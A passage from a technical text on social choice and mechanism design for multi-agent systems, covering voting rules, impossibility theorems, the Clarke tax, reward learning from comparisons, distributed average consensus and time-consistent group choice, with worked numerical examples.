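When there is a cycle, the order of voting decides the result. If the agents first choose between U and N and then put the winner against E, E wins. If they start with N and E, U wins, and if they start with U and E, N wins. A principal that sets the order can get whichever objective it likes while holding only honest majority votes.

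The order also gives agents a reason to lie. When the first vote is between U and N, agent 1 ends up with E, its last choice. If it votes for N instead of U, N wins and then beats E, so agent 1 gets N, its second choice.

If three agents each rank three objectives at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 per cent. Elkind and colleagues cite studies which suggest that cycles are rare in real elections, but this evidence is a poor guide to votes on a principal's objective because those votes often decide who gets what. When three agents divide a fixed amount by majority vote, some pair can always gain by taking the third's share, so every division loses to some other. A short list of objectives makes cycles less likely, but they can still occur with only three. When votes are repeated, a cycle can also keep the objective changing from round to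 round.

### Two impossibility theorems

Arrow's theorem shows that the difficulty isn't specific to majority voting. It applies to any rule that turns the rankings of a finite group of two or more agents into one collective ranking of at least three options. The collective ranking must be consistent, so if it puts U above N and N above E, it must put U above E. Starr and Kravitz (2009), in *Salvaging Majority Rule*, list the four conditions that no such rule can satisfy together:

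- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto principle: if every agent prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how each agent orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no agent's preferences automatically become the collective ones.

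A principal usually needs only one objective rather than a collective ranking, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to rules that pick a single winner. *Strategy-proof aggregation rules in median semilattices with applications to preference aggregation* (2022) states that if agents may have any ranking of the options and at least three options can win, every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. The theorem concerns rules that don't use chance. Under any other such rule, an agent can gain by lying for at least one combination of preferences, though not necessarily in every vote.

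Each way out gives up one of the assumptions and has a cost:

| Way out | What it gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let one agent decide | Non-dictatorship, in both theorems | The other ballots don't count |
| Fix the ranking in advance | The Pareto principle in Arrow's theorem, and three possible winners in Gibbard–Satterthwaite | No ballot counts |
| Use the Borda count | Independence, in Arrow's theorem only | Agents can still gain by lying |
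| Take a median on a line | The freedom to have any ranking, in both theorems | Fails if preferences are not single-peaked |
| Offer only two objectives | At least three options, in both theorems | Whoever picks the two has great influence |
| Draw one ballot at random | The absence of chance, in Gibbard–Satterthwaite | An objective with little support can win |
| Charge agents for their influence | The freedom to have any preferences, in Gibbard–Satterthwaite, since agents must value money in a particular way | Agents need money |

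With two objectives, the case for majority voting is strong. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) proves May's theorem, which says that with two options and an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters equally and all options equally, and never turns a winner into a loser because it gained support. Simple majority is also strategy-proof, because voting for a less-preferred option can only help that option.

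Using chance doesn't widen the choice of strategy-proof rules much. Gibbard extended his result in 1978 and, as Fickinger and colleagues summarise it, a strategy-proof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules that each either have only two possible outcomes or let a single agent choose. The difficulty of computing a profitable lie may also offer only limited protection. Elkind and colleagues report that manipulating some rules is hard in the worst case, but that many of these hardness results fail when preferences have a simple structure such as single-peakedness.

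### Majority, Borda and approval on the same ballots

In practice, a designer with three or more objectives has to accept that agents might misreport. The choice is then between rules that reward different kinds of support. The Borda count gives each objective a point for every objective that an agent ranks below it. Under approval voting, each agent approves as many objectives as it likes, and the one with the most approvals wins. Suppose nine agents vote like this:

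| Number of agents | Ranking | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | U-N-E | U |
| 2 | U-E-N | U and E |
| 4 | N-E-U | N and E |

The three rules pick three different winners:

| Count | U | N | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 5 | 4 | 0 | U |
| Borda points | 10 | 11 | 6 | N |
| Approvals | 5 | 4 | 6 | E |

Five of the nine agents rank U first, so it beats each of the other options five to four, but the remaining four agents all rank it last. N wins the Borda count because seven agents rank it first or second. E has the most approvals, although no agent ranks it first.

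The Borda result depends on E being on the ballot. If the designer removes E, which came last, U beats N by five points to four. Because Borda gives up independence, whoever draws up the list of options has power over the result. Agents can exploit this too. If two of the three agents with the ranking U-N-E claim to rank N last, N falls to 9 points and U wins with 10.

The approval result depends on how many options each agent approves, so it can change even when the rankings don't. If the first three agents also approve N, it wins with seven approvals. If the two agents with the ranking U-E-N approve only U, then U wins with five approvals, against four each for E and N.

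When people disagree about which objectives belong on the ballot, pairwise majority voting is the safest of the three, because adding or removing a losing objective can't change the results between the others. It still needs a fallback rule for cycles, and the designer should announce that rule before the vote. None of the three reflects how much each agent gains or loses, so if four agents would lose heavily under U, a bare majority is a weak reason to choose it.

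### Letting agents report amounts

If agents report how much they would gain, the rule can take account of their stakes, but an agent can then choose its units to get the policy it prefers. With policies A (12, 6, 3) and B (8, 5.5, 5), a finer scale for agent 3 can reverse the choice under both the sum and the minimum, as the earlier example showed. If the principal maximises the sum, agent 3 gains by multiplying its reports by any factor above 2.25. Tripling them, for example, makes B win by 28.5 to 27. Under the minimum, tripling them would make A win, which is worse for agent 3. An agent can instead gain under the minimum by understating its utilities. If agent 1 divides its reports by ten, it becomes the worst-off agent under both policies, with 1.2 under A and 0.8 under B, and the minimum selects A.

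Which option has the highest product depends on where each agent places zero, though not on the units each agent uses. Suppose agent 1 claims unavoidable costs of 0.5 and so reports 11.5 under A and 7.5 under B. The product is now 207 under A and 206.25 under B, so the principal switches to A.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that an agent's best policy stays the same if one doubles all its rewards or adds a constant to them, so its behaviour can't show which scale is right. A designer could rescale every agent's utilities to run from 0 for its worst policy to 1 for its best. But with only two policies, each agent then contributes 1 to the policy it prefers and 0 to the other, so adding up the utilities is the same as taking a majority vote.

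### The Clarke tax

The Clarke tax, which the economist E. H. Clarke proposed in 1971, also discourages exaggeration. Each agent states how much money each option is worth to it, and the option with the highest total wins. An agent pays only if its vote changed the winner, and it pays the difference between the other agents' total for the option that would otherwise have won and their total for the winner.

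In the example, agents 1, 2 and 3 value A over B by +4, +0.5 and −2. These values add up to +2.5, so A wins.

| Agent | Value of A over B | Total without this agent | Winner without this agent | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −1.5 | B | 1.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +2 | A | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | +4.5 | A | 0 |

Agent 1 pays 1.5 for a result worth 4 to it. If it overstated its value, it would still pay 1.5. If it stated less than 1.5, it would avoid the tax but lose the result. To get B, agent 3 would have to claim a loss of more than 4.5 and pay a tax of 4.5 for a gain of 2. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for each agent acting alone, whatever the others report.

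Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, proposed the tax as a way for software agents to agree on a joint action without negotiating. They also describe several practical drawbacks. The most awkward is that the tax can't be returned to the voters. If the three agents shared it equally, agent 3 would receive 0.5 by voting honestly but could get more by lying. If it claimed a loss of 4.4, A would still win, but agent 1's tax would rise to 3.9 and agent 2's to 0.4. Agent 3's share would then be about 1.43.

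The money must therefore leave the group, which is wasteful because the taxpayer could be better off without anyone else being worse off. Ephrati and Rosenschein note that the total tax usually shrinks as the group grows, since any single agent is then less likely to change the result. They suggest dividing the agents into separate voting groups and paying each group's tax to agents outside it. That works when different groups decide different things, but a vote on the principal's objective may affect everyone, in which case there are no outsiders to pay.

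Agents without a common currency can agree to work for others later instead of making payments. Someone then has to record and enforce these debts, and an agent might keep joining new groups to avoid the work it owes. The designer also has to decide in advance how the agents will share the work of carrying out the decision. If agents who say they want a result have to do more of that work, they have a reason to understate how much they want it.

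Ephrati and Rosenschein also warn that coalitions can manipulate the tax. If agent 2 claims that A is worth 2.1 to it instead of 0.5, A would win even without agent 1, so agent 1 pays no tax. Agent 2 still pays nothing, because A would also win without agent 2. The two agents can then split the 1.5 that agent 1 saves.

The Clarke tax has a deeper problem when the options are objectives, because it selects the option with the highest total value in money. If agents care only about their incomes and correctly predict what the principal will do, the sum will never lose a vote to the minimum, since the principal's policy under the sum is by definition the one with the highest total income. The tax gives agents a reason to report their stakes honestly, but choosing by total value already assumes the utilitarian answer to the question they are voting on. The tax is better suited to choices where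 agents care about things that the principal's objective leaves out.

### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues try to avoid the problem of units in decisions that unfold over time. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which a decision-maker moves between states, and its action in each state affects the immediate rewards and the chances of reaching other states. All agents share the same states and actions, but each has its own rewards, and the goal is to choose one policy for everyone.

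Having each agent rank every policy for a Borda count is impractical because even a small problem has far too many policies. The researchers instead describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a many-sided shape called the state-action occupancy polytope, and each point in it represents a policy. An agent's rank for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies the agent likes no better than that one. An agent's ranks stay the same if it changes its units or zero point.

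The simplest case has one state and two actions, say applying policy A and applying policy B. The polytope is then a line, and each point on it gives the share of time, p, for which the principal applies A. Agents 1 and 2 prefer A, so their rank for this point is p. Agent 3 prefers B, so its rank is 1 − p. The Borda count adds the ranks to get 1 + p, which is highest when the principal always applies A. Another rule, max-quantile, maximizes the lowest rank, so it selects p = 0.5 and the principal applies each policy half the time.

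There is provably always a policy that every agent ranks at 1/e (about 37 per cent) or higher, and no larger guarantee holds for every problem. It is computationally hard to find, even approximately, the policy that is the favourite of the largest number of agents.

The rules were tested in simulations of five warehouses, where an inspector can visit only one at a time and unvisited warehouses may develop problems. In one version, each of five agents cared about a different warehouse. The Gini index of inequality was 0.44 when the inspector maximised the sum of the agents' rewards, 0.29 when it maximised the minimum reward, and about 0.02 under both the Borda count and max-quantile. The gap was smaller with ten agents who cared about random sets of warehouses. The index was then about 0.20 for the sum, 0.21 for the minimum, 0.10 for Borda and 0.06 for max-quantile.

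These results partly reflect the design of the test. The agents' losses were on different scales, but the test measured inequality after rescaling everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1. If the original scales meant nothing, the sum and the minimum were bound to do badly. But if some agents really lost more from a problem at a warehouse, a rule that ignores this would be less fair than the figures suggest.

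The method also chooses a policy directly instead of giving the principal an objective. In the simulations only the inspector acts, whereas in a multi-agent system the agents respond to the principal's rules. A designer would have to predict those responses before working out which outcomes are achievable. Because a policy's rank depends on how many worse policies exist, adding many bad policies can change the ranks of the good ones.

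### Learning the objective from demonstrations

Agents can also show what they want by acting. Fickinger and colleagues study a robot that learns people's rewards by watching them do a task, then maximises the sum of those rewards. The demonstrations work as ballots, so Gibbard's theorem applies, and people can gain by demonstrating something other than what they want.

One common learning method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations, so it has the same weakness as the mean of reported weights. A strategic person works out which demonstration would bring the average to their own favourite and gives the closest one they can. Likewise, the agent that wanted a weight of 0.9 would need to report 5 × 0.9 minus the sum of the other four reports, or 2.9, so it reports the maximum of 1. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can compute the best false demonstration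 quickly, and they compute one in a small grid world.

Alamdari and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that manipulation would be difficult if the designer inferred rewards from behaviour, because an agent would have to act in a way that led the learning method to the false conclusion it wanted. They did not test this, and the grid-world result is a reason to doubt it, although that result concerns a different way of combining preferences.

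Fickinger and colleagues propose discouraging dishonest demonstrations by having people demonstrate through real work, so that a false demonstration gives them a worse result from that work. Let β be the importance of the demonstration's own results relative to the robot's later behaviour. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, and β is greater than M, no voter benefits from lying under any voting rule. A smaller β also reduces the incentive to lie. With three voters, three options and a plurality vote, a third of all possible preferences give a voter some reason to lie when β is 0, but a ninth do when β is 1.

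In the grid world, however, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100. β would usually be small, because an objective that will guide the principal for a long round matters far more to the agents than a short demonstration. In an earlier version of the work, Fickinger and colleagues show that longer demonstrations reduce the incentive to lie. But during the demonstrations people pursue their own goals, and the robot is not yet maximising the total.

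Even honest demonstrations may not reveal which action has the highest total value. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. The robot can learn about second choices by rewarding a person only the first time they choose each action, which encourages them to choose their next favorite afterward.

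### Pairwise comparisons as an implicit vote

Developers of language models often learn an objective from pairwise comparisons. People choose the better of two outputs, and the developers fit a reward model to these choices. Many use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and assumes that the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores.

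If the program pools everyone's choices, it is in effect counting votes. The best-fitting scores make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. When every pair appears equally often, the scores therefore rank the options by wins, which is also their Borda order. If the nine agents in the earlier example each compare all three pairs of objectives, N wins 11 comparisons, U wins 10 and E wins 6. The learned reward ranks N first, although five of the nine agents prefer U to N.

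The choice of comparisons matters as much as the list of objectives does in a Borda count. If the program asks only about U and N, U comes first. Agents can also manipulate the result in the same way. If two of the agents who rank U-N-E say they prefer E to N, N loses two wins and U moves into first place.

Alamdari and colleagues mention two alternatives from 2024. One maximises the product or the minimum of the different groups' rewards, so the designer must decide how to compare the units of those rewards. The other uses maximal lotteries, which draw an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option is more likely to beat the drawn option in a majority vote than to lose to it. For the nine agents, this method always selects U. For the three agents whose preferences form a cycle, it selects each objective with probability one third.

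## Collecting and counting the votes

Someone has to collect the ballots and apply the voting rule. The principal is the obvious choice because it needs to know the result anyway, but it has a stake in the result. Suppose five agents vote on the weight given to the minimum, and the median is 0.4. If the principal wants to favour total income and announces 0.3, no agent can tell, because each has seen only its own ballot.

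Even a principal that counts the votes honestly learns what every agent wants and can use that information later. If the rankings form a majority cycle, the principal knows which order of votes will produce the objective it prefers. The operator of an online marketplace could work out from the ballots which sellers expect to earn most, and charge them higher fees.

A neutral counter has no such stake, but *Tutorial on Dynamic Average Consensus* (Kia, Van Scoy and colleagues, 2018) lists other drawbacks of gathering all reports in one place. The count fails if the counter fails, the workload grows with the number of agents, and sensitive reports are exposed. The tutorial also describes flooding, in which agents pass on every report they receive until everyone has the full set. Any agent can then check the result, but all of them can read each other's ballots.

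### Public and private ballots

Agents may vote differently when others can see their votes. In the three agents' vote between the sum (policy A) and the minimum (policy B), agent 2 gains 0.5 from A and agent 3 gains 2 from B. Suppose agent 3 is agent 2's best customer, so in a public vote agent 2 gives 70 per cent weight to its own gain and 30 per cent to agent 3's. The weighted gains are 0.35 from A and 0.6 from B, so agent 2 votes for B. B wins two to one, although A would have won a secret ballot by the same margin.

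Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, model influence by treating each agent's public utility as a weighted average of everyone's true utilities, with weights that add up to 1. In their example, two agents choose a point on a line. The leader gives 0.9 of the weight to its own utility, while the follower gives 0.6 to the leader's and 0.4 to its own. The total of the true utilities is highest at 0.82, but the total of the public utilities is highest at 0.38. Judged by the public utilities, 0.82 even looks inefficient, because another point seems at least as good for both agents.

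They call a rule groupthink-proof if it picks the same option from the public utilities as from the true ones, whatever the pattern of influence. They prove that no such rule exists unless all agents have the same favourite. The theorem covers rules that add up utilities with positive weights, a class in which they include the sum and the minimum. When agents 1 and 3 have different favourites, the pattern of influence can change the result. If everyone defers almost entirely to agent 1, the public utilities are nearly copies of agent 1's, so the rule picks agent 1's favourite. If everyone defers to agent 3, it picks agent 3's. The true utilities are the same in both cases, so in at least one of them the rule must pick a different option from the one it would pick from the true utilities.

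This is a worst-case result, and mild influence will often leave the winner unchanged. It also applies only to rules that see nothing but public votes. Adachi and colleagues therefore combine cheap public votes, such as a show of hands, with a smaller number of costly private ones, such as one-to-one interviews. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The facilitator who runs the vote picks the option that could improve most on the previous one, given what it knows so far about the agents' utilities.
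2. The agents vote publicly between the two options.
3. If the facilitator's estimates for this pair are still too uncertain, it also asks each agent in private.
4. It compares public with private answers to estimate who influences whom, and uses the estimate to correct the public votes.

Private votes become rarer as the process goes on. With the setting used in the experiments, their total number grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, ignoring slower-growing factors. This works because influence is easier to learn than utility. In the worst case, collecting 16 times as many private votes cuts the error in estimated influence to about a quarter, but the error in estimated utilities only to about half.

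The researchers tested the method on ten synthetic and real-world tasks, including agreeing on a room temperature, building a team and planning a trip. On the real-world tasks, it found good options faster and with fewer private votes than either a version that treated the group as a single person or one that ignored the link between public and private votes. In one test with an egalitarian objective, it even outperformed a version that was given the pattern of influence from the start but used only public votes. The results are encouraging, but the researchers compared the method only with simplified forms of itself.

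The method is a poor fit for a vote on the objective, because the facilitator has to choose the welfare function in advance, and that choice already settles the objective. The method sorts utilities from lowest to highest and weights them in the proportions 1, ρ, ρ² and so on, where ρ = 1 gives the utilitarian objective and a ρ near 0 the egalitarian one. For the three agents, A wins if ρ is above about 0.65 and B wins if it is below. The method is more useful once the agents have settled the objective and the principal needs honest information about how policies affect them.

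It doesn't hide preferences from the facilitator either. A facilitator that has learned the pattern of influence can use an agent's public votes to work out what it would have said in private, so the principal should not be the facilitator if it isn't meant to see preferences.

Some influence between agents is also useful. Adachi and colleagues mention that it can clear up confusion. Agents voting on an objective have to predict what the principal will do, and one that has predicted wrongly may vote better after hearing from the others. A sensible compromise is to let agents discuss the options in public and vote in private.

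### Averaging without a counter

If the ballot asks for a number, such as a weight, the agents can compute the average themselves by exchanging numbers with their neighbours in a network. Control engineers use this method, called average consensus, for groups of sensors and robots. They call it static if the reports are fixed and dynamic if the reports may change during the computation. These terms describe only how the votes are counted, so a scheme can use either kind whether its agents vote once or repeatedly.

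In the static version, agent i starts with its own report, so xᵢ(0) = uᵢ, and then repeatedly moves towards its neighbours' values:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ [xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)]

Here k counts the exchanges, the sum runs over agent i's neighbours, and ε is the step size. With four agents in a ring and a step of 1/4, the values develop like this:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
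| Reports | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| After 1 exchange | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After 2 exchanges | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| After 3 exchanges | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The values approach 0.5, the mean of the reports. The mean stays the same because when one agent adds an amount in response to a neighbour, that neighbour subtracts the same amount.

Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give conditions under which this works. With two-way links, it is enough for the network to be connected and the step to be smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has. Each new value is then a weighted average of the agent's own value and its neighbours' values, so the highest value falls and the lowest rises until all are equal. A later note, *On graph theoretic results underlying the analysis of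 consensus in multi-agent systems*, corrects "a pretty serious mistake" in the 2007 paper, but this argument for two-way links does not depend on that paper.

In the ring, the step must be below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, each agent replaces its value with the average of its two neighbours' values. The four values become 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, and they alternate this way forever.

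Small changes to the formula can also give some agents more weight than others. If each agent moves towards the average of its neighbours' values instead of adding up the differences, its weight in the result is proportional to its number of neighbours. In a network where one agent is linked to three others that have no other links, the central agent counts as much as the other three together. One-way links can also make agents' weights unequal, unless each agent's incoming and outgoing links have the same total weight.

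How long the count takes depends on the network's algebraic connectivity, λ₂, a number computed from its links. It is zero if the network is split into separate parts and tends to be larger when agents are better connected. In the ring of four, λ₂ is 2 and the disagreement halves with each exchange after the first. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe a ring of 20 agents, each linked to its four nearest neighbours, where λ₂ is 0.48. The formula of Kia and colleagues gives a best step for this ring that multiplies the disagreement by about 0.86 per exchange, so reducing it to 1 per cent takes around 30 exchanges. If agents also use their values from one exchange earlier, the factor eventually falls to about 0.57.

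These algorithms compute a mean and do nothing about misreporting, which a mean encourages.

But agents can use the same method to find a median. Suppose the five agents with favourites of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 each enter 1 if they want a weight above 0.5 and 0 if they don't. The average is 2/5, so the median is no higher than 0.5. A second count, on whether the weight should be above 0.25, gives 4/5, so the median is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further count halves the range. If preferences are single-peaked, an agent that answers falsely can only push the range away from its own favourite.

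### Reports that change during the count

In the static version, the reports matter only at the start. If agent 4 changes its report from 0.8 to 0.4 after the values have settled at 0.5, they stay at 0.5. In the dynamic version, each agent also adds any change in its own report:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ [xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)] + [uᵢ(k+1) − uᵢ(k)]

Agent 4's value then drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The next exchange gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the values approach 0.4, the new mean.

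If reports keep changing, the agents' values lag behind the mean. Suppose agent 4 raises its report by 0.01 at every exchange while the others keep theirs. The mean rises by 0.0025 each time. Agent 4's value ends up 0.0125 too high, while agent 2, on the opposite side of the ring, stays 0.0075 too low, which puts it three exchanges behind. For a version in which agents adjust continuously, Kia and colleagues prove that the error eventually stays within

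γ / λ₂

where γ measures how fast the reports change after subtracting the change they have in common. If all reports rise together at the same rate, they cause no lag.

Restarting the static version whenever reports change can work much worse than using the dynamic version. In a simulation by Kia and colleagues, six agents in a one-way ring measured a changing quantity every two seconds. The static version had too little time to settle between measurements, while the dynamic version, which kept its earlier progress, followed the average closely. But agents who vote on an objective once per round usually have plenty of time for 30 exchanges, so running a fresh static count at each vote is simpler and works just as well. The dynamic version is worth using only if agents may revise their reports faster than the network can settle.

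It also has a flaw for voting, because an agent can still affect the result after it leaves. If agent 4 leaves after the values have settled at 0.5, the other three agents' reports average 0.4, but their values stay at 0.5. Kia and colleagues saw this kind of lasting error in a simulation of four robots when one left and another took its place. A more robust version, which also pulls each agent's value towards its own report, recovered after a short disturbance, though such versions generally converge more slowly. A fresh static count avoids the problem.

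In both basic versions, the first number an agent sends is its report, so ballots aren't secret. To keep them secret, Kia and colleagues recommend an algorithm from *Dynamic Average Consensus under Limited Control Authority and Privacy Requirements* (2014). With this algorithm, even an eavesdropper who records every message can't uniquely reconstruct any agent's report.

### An agent that never moves

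One agent that ignores the procedure can do far more damage than one that lies on its ballot. If agent 4 reports 1 instead of 0.8 and then follows the rules, the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If it keeps its value at 0.8, the others move towards it at every exchange and end up at 0.8 too, and if it holds 1, they end up at 1. In both cases the other three reports have no effect on the result. A faulty program that keeps sending the same number does as much damage as a malicious agent that does so.

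Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that a group with two stubborn agents holding different values never agrees. If agent 2 stays at 0.4 and agent 4 at 0.8, agents 1 and 3 settle at 0.6. This is less harmful than it looks, because the principal can see that the count has failed. With a single stubborn agent, all the agents report the same number, so the principal sees no sign of a problem.

Each agent can defend against faulty neighbours by ignoring the most extreme ones, but this requires a well-connected network. In the ring, an agent that ignores its highest and lowest neighbours has none left. The defence can also exclude honest agents with unusual preferences, so the result may no longer be the mean.

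Another defence is to have agents sign their messages and let an auditor recompute the updates. In a static count, the auditor can then easily find an agent that should have updated its value but didn't. In a dynamic count, that agent can claim that its own report keeps rising. But to hold the group at 0.8 while the others report 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, agent 4 would have to claim a report of 2, which is above the maximum weight of 1. An auditor who adds up the claimed changes would notice this, but would also learn how each agent voted.

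## Voting once and keeping the result

An accurate count shows the principal what the agents want on the day of the vote, but a static scheme uses that result in every later round.

### Reasons to keep the objective fixed

Agents can plan further ahead if they know what the principal will aim for. Suppose agent 1 can spend 5 on equipment that will raise its income by 2 in each of the next four rounds, but only while the principal applies policy A, which it does when its objective is the sum. If the objective stays the sum, the equipment brings in 8 and agent 1 buys it. If the agents vote again before every round and agent 1 thinks the sum has an even chance of winning each vote, it expects only 4 and doesn't buy. Total income is then lower even if the sum wins every vote.

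A fixed objective also helps a principal that learns by trial and error. Zheng and colleagues found that training a tax planner and the agents together is unstable even when the objective stays constant. Changing the objective after each vote would make training harder, since the taxes the planner had learned for the sum might work poorly for the minimum, but their results don't show how much harder. A designer could reduce the difficulty by training the principal on every objective on the ballot before the first vote.

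Some plans are worth starting only if the group will finish them. Agents who share a depleted lake might agree to fish very little for five rounds so that the stock can recover. They give up fish in the early rounds, and a new vote in round 4 could lift the limit before there is much to catch.

### What a fixed objective costs

The agents' reasons for voting as they did can stop applying after the vote. In the earlier examples, agent 2 would have switched from the sum to the minimum once its income under A fell, or once the principal discovered policy D. A static scheme keeps the sum in both cases, although two of the three agents would now vote against it. The scheme also binds agents that join later. The principal's policies may themselves change what agents want.

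The designer can write foreseeable changes into the objective. The agents could vote for "maximise total income, unless someone's income falls below 2, then maximise the lowest income". They still vote only once, and everyone knows in advance when the principal will switch goals. These clauses can't cover unforeseen events, so a static scheme is easier to justify for a system that runs briefly or whose members rarely change.

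### A plan can come undone although nobody changes their mind

When some agents are more patient than others, a second vote can overturn the first even if nothing has changed.

Economists describe patience with a discount factor. An agent with a factor of 0.5 values a unit of utility half as much if it comes one period later and a quarter as much if it comes two periods later. Suppose one agent has a factor of 0.5 and another has 0.9, and the principal maximises the sum of their discounted utilities. The principal can give each agent 10 units of utility now or 13 one period later. It also has to plan whether to give each agent 10 units in period 10 or 13 in period 11.

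| Option, valued in period 0 | Agent with 0.5 | Agent with 0.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 13 one period later | 6.5 | 11.7 | 18.2 |
| 10 in period 10 | 0.01 | 3.49 | 3.50 |
| 13 in period 11 | 0.01 | 4.08 | 4.09 |

The principal takes 10 now and plans to wait for 13 when the later choice comes. But if it adds up the agents' utilities again in period 10, taking 10 totals 20 and waiting for 13 totals 18.2, as before, so it abandons the plan and takes the 10.

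The impatient agent always preferred the 10 and the patient agent always preferred the 13, but the strength of their preferences changed. In period 0, the impatient agent hardly cares what happens in period 10, so the patient agent's preference determines the result. In period 10, the impatient agent would gain 3.5 by taking the 10, while the patient agent would gain only 1.7 by waiting. A majority vote between these two options would not reverse in this way, because it ignores the strength of preferences.

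### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

The problem isn't limited to sums. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study groups that choose a single stream of consumption for all their members, as a household might choose how much of its budget to spend each year. Each member has a constant discount factor and adds up its discounted utility from every period. The group ranks streams with a collective utility function, which has to meet these conditions:

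- Unanimity: if every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- Time consistency, in Jackson and Yariv's sense: the group's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a period later, and it doesn't depend on periods in which the two streams are identical.
- Smoothness: small changes in consumption have smooth effects on the group's utility (formally, the function is twice continuously differentiable).

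If all the members have different discount factors, the only functions that meet these conditions are based on one member's preferences alone. The choice of member may depend on the group's preferences. If all members have the same discount factor, averaging their utilities meets the conditions.

The proof starts from a result that the economist Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960, which implies that a time-consistent group must itself have a constant discount factor. Suppose the two agents settle on 0.7, halfway between their own factors. Someone then offers each of them 48 more now, 140 less in the next period and 100 more in the period after that. If utility equals income, the offer is worth:

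| Discount factor | Now | One period later | Two periods later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (impatient agent) | 48 | −70 | 25 | +3 |
| 0.9 (patient agent) | 48 | −126 | 81 | +3 |
| 0.7 (group) | 48 | −98 | 49 | −1 |

The impatient agent wants to accept the offer for its early gain and the patient agent for its late one, but the group's function rejects it because a discount factor between theirs gives too much weight to the loss in the middle. This violates unanimity. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such an offer for any group factor that lies between the members' factors without matching one of them. If the group's factor is higher or lower than every member's, a choice between less now and more later is enough to violate unanimity. The group must therefore use some member's factor, and a similar argument shows that it must also use that member's utility function.

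The sum of utilities respects unanimity, so it cannot be time consistent. For the two agents, the sum implies a discount factor of 0.70 between periods 0 and 1, about 0.76 between 1 and 2, and about 0.81 between 2 and 3, and the factor keeps rising towards 0.9. The group is thus less patient about the present than about the future, which economists call present bias. Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum has this bias if at least two members with different discount factors have nonzero weight and all members get the same utility from a given amount of consumption.

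Majority voting fails in another way when the ballot lists whole streams. Take three agents with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and two possible changes to a steady income:

| Plan | Change in each of three periods | Gain with factor 0 | Gain with factor 0.5 | Gain with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Y | +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

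X beats the steady plan, Y beats X, and the steady plan beats Y, each by two votes to one. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist whenever there are at least three agents with the same utility function, no majority shares a discount factor, and the agents can choose among all possible streams. A ballot with only a few streams may happen to avoid these cycles.

### People who choose for a group

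Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which 60 participants each made 38 choices for groups of three other people. The researchers assigned discount factors to the group members and mostly showed participants the resulting payoffs, so that nobody had to calculate them. One pair of choices looked like this:

| Option | Member 1 (0.2) | Member 2 (0.9) | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
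| 105 at once | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of participants chose the earlier payment in the first choice and the later payment in the second. Across three such pairs of choices, the researchers classed 75 per cent of participants as present-biased and one person as time-consistent. The rest were biased towards the future or reversed in both directions. Random choices would be consistent on all three pairs one time in eight, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

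The payoff totals explain much of this inconsistency. Anyone who picks the larger total in the table chooses the earlier payment in the first choice and the later payment in the second. Just under a third of participants behaved as if they only added up payoffs, and the others also disliked inequality. The experiment supports the claim that people who consider others' interests will make inconsistent choices. It is weaker evidence that groups abandon their plans, because nobody had to make a plan and then reconsider it when the time came.

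### How weights can keep a plan consistent

Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups either need some way to commit themselves or will reverse their decisions. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can stick to its plans without a dictator. They distinguish three properties that are easy to confuse:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Time consistency | The group still prefers its earlier plan when the later dates arrive |
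| Time invariance | The group ranks future streams in the same way on every date, always counting from that date |
| Stationarity | On any one date, delaying two options equally doesn't change how the group ranks them |

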